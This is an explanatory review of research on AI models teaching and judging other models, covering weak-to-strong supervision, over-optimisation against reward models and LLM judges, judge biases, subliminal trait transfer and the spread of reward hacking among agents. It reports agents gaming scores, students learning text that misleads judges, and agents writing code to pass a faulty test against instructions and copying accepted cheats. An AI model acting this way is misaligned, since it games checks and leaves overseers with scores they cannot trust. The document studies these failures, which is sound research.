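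The student model's prior knowledge seems to matter more than the details of training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards the model generated itself. Training failed for models whose reasoning did not support their correct answers. These models soon earned high rewards but had memorised the answers. Training them first on worked examples of reasoning fixed this, but more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help.

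### Agents that look for better teaching methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to research this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters, a student model with 4 billion, and a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. A server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each method they submitted.

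Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how little a weak teacher may need to contribute. It looks inside the student's network for a pattern that splits the examples into two groups consistently, whichever answer comes first. The pattern alone does not show which group is which. The teacher's labels settle that by majority, and they also help to pick out the examples worth training on. Most of the skill comes from the student, and the teacher supplies the direction. (This is not inter-agent teaching in the strict sense, because the method reads the student's internals.)

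The figure of 0.97 probably overstates performance on new data, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and the server scored them on the same test set used for the final result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports how the two best methods did on other tasks. The best reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied on what the student could already do, which was much less in coding.

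They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They had tested only one way of reading the model's preferences, and they suspect that a better one would have helped.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents the broader problem of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

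Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on all three of its benchmarks would score 0.5. One that closed 90% on two and nothing on the third would score 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving on a single benchmark.

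The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these failures submitted 30 ideas covering seven of them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest. The researchers each had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is still informative about teaching, because a reliable score makes repeated attempts possible.

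In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. So a teacher can improve a student more capable than itself, but these two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index (156 and 158), a much smaller gap than between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

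### Large tasks with a check

In 2026, agents became very good at long mathematical problems and unfamiliar games, which suggests that size and delay are not the main obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The model also helped to solve long-standing open problems. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so nobody has to trust the author.

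ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% at launch. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, using an OpenAI adapter that preserved its reasoning between calls. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but that the model matched and surpassed them.

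### A small task without a check

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task where no program can supply the answer, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

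Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when the person whose preference served as the label felt strongly confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. A stricter estimate, from the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals, is 83%.

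The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others were statistically no better than chance. This is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing on 92 pairs would typically score about 60%. However, Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also raised its agreement from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

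Some of the errors arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they and the researchers had been instructed not to. The models did this mostly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question, if the 69% and its overall accuracy come from the same runs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the order of the proposals was reversed.

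Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some but not others. Judging by their explanations, the models often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance. People had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while the models used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. Both points are reasonable, and more time might raise both figures.

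The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the 50 proposals to see which work. *TastyBench* used a more objective measure by asking models to predict which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models were bad at this too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research.

### Complexity or the missing check

These results suggest that the lack of a way to check answers is now a larger obstacle than the length of the task. Agents do well on long mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, but poorly on a single choice between two proposals.

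A reliable check makes a low success rate acceptable. Suppose an agent writes a correct proof once in 100 attempts. With a perfect checker, 500 attempts will almost certainly be enough to find one. If the checker is instead a judge that accepts 60% of correct proofs and 40% of wrong ones, only about 1.5% of the proofs it accepts will be correct, and more attempts won't change that. Anthropic makes a similar point about research, where many cheap experiments might compensate for a lack of good judgement, as long as someone can evaluate the results.

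The comparison between proofs and proposals is imperfect because mathematics and research planning also differ in other ways, including how much good training material exists. People were also unreliable judges of the proposals until they had discussed them and dropped the doubtful cases, so an agent that replaced one hurried researcher might not be much less reliable. But when the task is to judge what people want, human preferences are the standard, and an agent that fails to predict them teaches the wrong goal.

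A check may also cover only part of what matters. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics test, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. In the coding test, another agent ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

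Their safeguard against lost ability was also loose, because it rejected a method only if a model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The best methods all passed, yet all of them lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to others.

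Slow feedback is still a problem even when the check is good. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. They expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, and measuring these would take many long runs. Other failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get.

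Anthropic suggests a way to extend automated research to tasks with no way to check the results. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train agents to evaluate vaguer work, such as planning a research project. However, the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not transfer reliably.

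## Errors and traits that students take from agent teachers

An agent teacher can harm its student even if it is competent, helps at the right time and recognises good work. The student may learn to exploit the teacher's mistakes, and may pick up habits that nobody meant to teach.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Early in training, a student usually raises its score by getting better at the task. As the easy improvements run out, more of its gains come from behaviour that the judge overrates. The judge's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

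Measuring reward model overoptimization with people would require a huge number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained students against a smaller model and tracked the scores the gold model gave the students.

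The gold score depended on d, the distance between the student's answers and those it gave at the start. (Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) The researchers compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, in which the student writes n answers and the judge picks one. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

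best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge. A high α means quality improves quickly at first, and a high β means the judge's errors soon outweigh that improvement. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Here is an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
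| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Beyond about 148 answers, adding more mostly turns up ones that the judge overrates. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger judges and more labels gave better results. Training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing, so the labels had to be new. Penalizing KL divergence to keep the student close to its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. Larger students gained less from training but did not exploit the judge any more than smaller ones.

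In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same curve for methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it.

### Students that fool language-model judges

A language model can judge every new answer directly, so its labels do not go out of date the way a reward model's can. Students still find its weaknesses, however. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run that collapsed because the judge rewarded answers with no real content. Leading commercial models had the same weakness. The researchers trained a judge that resists such answers, but such training only protects against tricks someone has already noticed.

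Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems. A judge read each solution without knowing the right answer. The table shows how many answers to 200 new problems the judge accepted and how many were correct, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Student's parameters | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
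| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

A judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger student's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had kept it from improving. The smaller student did not detectably improve even with the true reward, but it did not collapse as it had under the weakest judges. Under the judges, accuracy never clearly rose before it fell, which is worse than Gao's curve, in which the student improves for a while first.

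Within a model family, larger judges were harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that size only delays the problem. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, nearly all the students trained with them reached the highest possible score from those judges, while the gold judge's scores for the same students eventually fell. A KL penalty did not prevent this.

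One student of a judge that did reason learned to avoid the tasks and write text that misled the judge, which the researchers discovered by reading 100 of its answers. Students of such judges had seemed to avoid the problem because the gold judge's scores kept rising too. The same student beat a baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not help.

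Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted these results. The largest non-reasoning judge matched the gold judge's scores slightly better than the smallest successful reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its students did far worse when the gold judge scored them.

Fresh labels during training can stop an exploit if the judge recognises it, as in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. The judges in Wang's and Liu's experiments also scored new answers throughout training, but they made the same mistake every time. Some of the fresh labels therefore have to come from a person, or from a judge with better information, such as the correct answer. People discovered the exploit in Liu and colleagues' experiment, just as they had discovered Motif's hallucinated Oracles.

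### Biases for position, length and style

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Unlike noise, bias does not cancel out over many labels, and a student can learn to produce more of whatever the bias favours.

Position bias is the easiest to measure because researchers can show the same two answers in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models this way. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges chose the first answer 61% to 66% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found an average preference for the first answer in all five languages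 it tested.

Repeating a question with the answers in the same order does not reveal a judge's position bias, because a biased judge can be very consistent. Two of Norman and colleagues' judges had a position bias above 10 points but gave almost identical verdicts when the question was repeated.

Averaging over both answer orders, as Lee and colleagues do, removes most of the harm, because a judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, which do not mislead the student. According to earlier work cited by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%.

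Estimates of length bias vary more:

- Norman and colleagues found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.
- In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Phi-4-mini by 2.0 points less.
- When two answers had nearly equal scores, judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* chose the longer one between 55% and 81% of the time.
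- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.
- For judges that also read images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than order.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which pairs of answers were compared. When one answer is clearly better, length hardly affects the verdict. The figures for close pairs are more relevant to training, because a student's attempts at the same question are often about equally good, so a small preference for length can decide which attempt the student learns from.

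Researchers can test whether a judge rewards length itself by padding an answer with filler and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked padded answers down but still preferred longer answers that were more complete. Human labels can help subtract any remaining bias, as in Xia and colleagues' methods.

Judges also appear biased towards their own model's answers, partly because of ordinary mistakes. A weak judge makes many mistakes on hard questions, and some happen to benefit its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing each judge with others of similar ability. The correction reduced the measured bias of Llama 3.1-8B from 49% to 3.2% on one benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers.

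### Errors that the judge and student share

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and a judge that favors its own answers is a special case of this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random.

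Suppose a student and every judge get the same 900 of these questions wrong. Each judge accepts the student's answer if it matches the judge's own. If wrong answers are random, the first judge accepts a third of the student's answers, or 300. A second judge accepts a third of those 300, so both judges accept 100.

Now suppose that on 360 of the questions, one wrong option is so misleading that every model picks it, and that the models choose at random on the other 540. The first judge accepts 360 + 180 = 540 wrong answers, or 60%, as in Kim and colleagues' data. The table shows how many wrong answers get through when several judges must all accept an answer.

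| Judges | Random errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 540 |
| 2 | 100 | 420 |
| 3 | 33 | 380 |
| 10 | 0 | 360 |

Extra judges soon eliminate the random errors, but they never catch the 360 shared ones. Because the judges all agree on those answers, there is no sign that they need checking. Training would then make the student more confident in them.

Using varied judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. Models from the same company shared more errors, so it makes sense to mix companies. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and designs, so the problem may grow as judges improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge that was cheaper and faster, and found that both made largely the same mistakes.

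People can find shared errors by checking a random sample of the answers that every judge accepted. If 5% of these answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is 39%. The sample must also be new. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers adjusted until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set.

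### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can take on a teacher's traits even when the teacher's output contains no visible mistakes. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

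1. The researchers instructed a teacher to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued thousands of number sequences, and a program discarded any output that was not in the right format.
3. A student built from the same base model trained on 10,000 of these outputs. It never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.
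5. Both students answered questions about their favourite animal.

In many cases, students named the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control student did. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect for harmful tendencies as well as favourite animals, and with training data made up of numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

The repeat experiments produced some very large effects and some that were the opposite of the teacher's trait. In the tests of preferences for politicians, one student built from the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. The model Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

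Filtering the data is unlikely to help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary numbers, and it did hardly better than chance.

Researchers soon disagreed about how robust the effect is. Most experiments had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the whole model was trained. Transfer also usually faded when the student's general instructions changed between training and testing.

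*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned part of this result. Lower ranks need a higher learning rate, and once the researchers adjusted it, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on the same 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Training all the weights did pass on the trait when there was far more data.

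Penalties that hold a student close to its starting point are a common defence against over-optimisation, but Feng and colleagues found that they strengthened subliminal learning. New data from the same teacher also strengthened it, so fresh labels, another usual safeguard, could make this problem worse.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model for a trait to transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) supports this with a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary, unrelated requests, and students trained on its answers. A student from the same base model improved from about 27% to as much as 59.8% on letter counting. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the skill when taught directly.

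Other evidence suggests a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't essential. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found significant transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, size or family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction given to the teacher shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because this helps it reproduce the numbers. Part of this direction is specific to the model, so the same numbers push a different model less reliably towards the trait.

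### Traits passed on by a judge

In those experiments, the teacher wrote the training data. A judge can pass much less information to the student, because it only labels or scores what the student has written.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, showed that preference labels alone can pass a judge's trait to a student. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each request. A judge instructed to love a particular animal picked a preferred and a rejected sequence, based on how much that instruction raised the probability of each. Students trained on these labels showed a stronger preference for the animal than a control student did, and reversing the labels weakened that preference. The effect was weak for pandas, and a second round of training strengthened it in some cases.

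In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) extended the finding to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores each attempt. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference clearly moved towards its own judge's. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also affected students' answers in some settings.

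Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, so using a judge unrelated to the student is a sensible precaution. It may be more useful against transfer than against shared errors, which also occur between unrelated models.

Human auditors have to examine the student, because reading its training data would reveal nothing. The most direct test compares the student with a control student on questions unrelated to the training. Feng and colleagues recommend including everyday requests, such as one for a short story, because direct questions about a preference can miss most of the transfer.

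### Cheating learned from teammates

Agents can also learn from one another when none of them is trying to teach. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes AI agents that could read their teammates' work and followed the examples they had just read. This isn't teaching by Da Silva and colleagues' definition, because the teammates don't share their work to help another agent learn. It isn't training either, because the agents' parameters never change.

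In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure. The first three rows of the table cover agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
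| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A third of the agents still cheated, probably because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and no teammates' work to read, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, none of 3,055 agents in the same networks cheated on a second problem.

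Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these figures measure how cheating spreads more than how often it starts. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, but largely because they had read in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass.

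The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar behaviour outside these experiments, in a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a flaw in the checking program, and the system automatically saved the fraudulent proofs to a shared library, where other agents read them while looking for good techniques.

Cause and effect are harder to establish in such incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in one case, agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chose what each agent saw.

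Mixing different models might slow the spread of cheats, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict whether it will copy them.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection did. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the cheat was labeled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

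This suggests removing a cheat from the shared record as soon as a reviewer or auditor finds it, instead of only marking it as rejected. Replacing agents that have already seen the cheat may also help. Among new agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.
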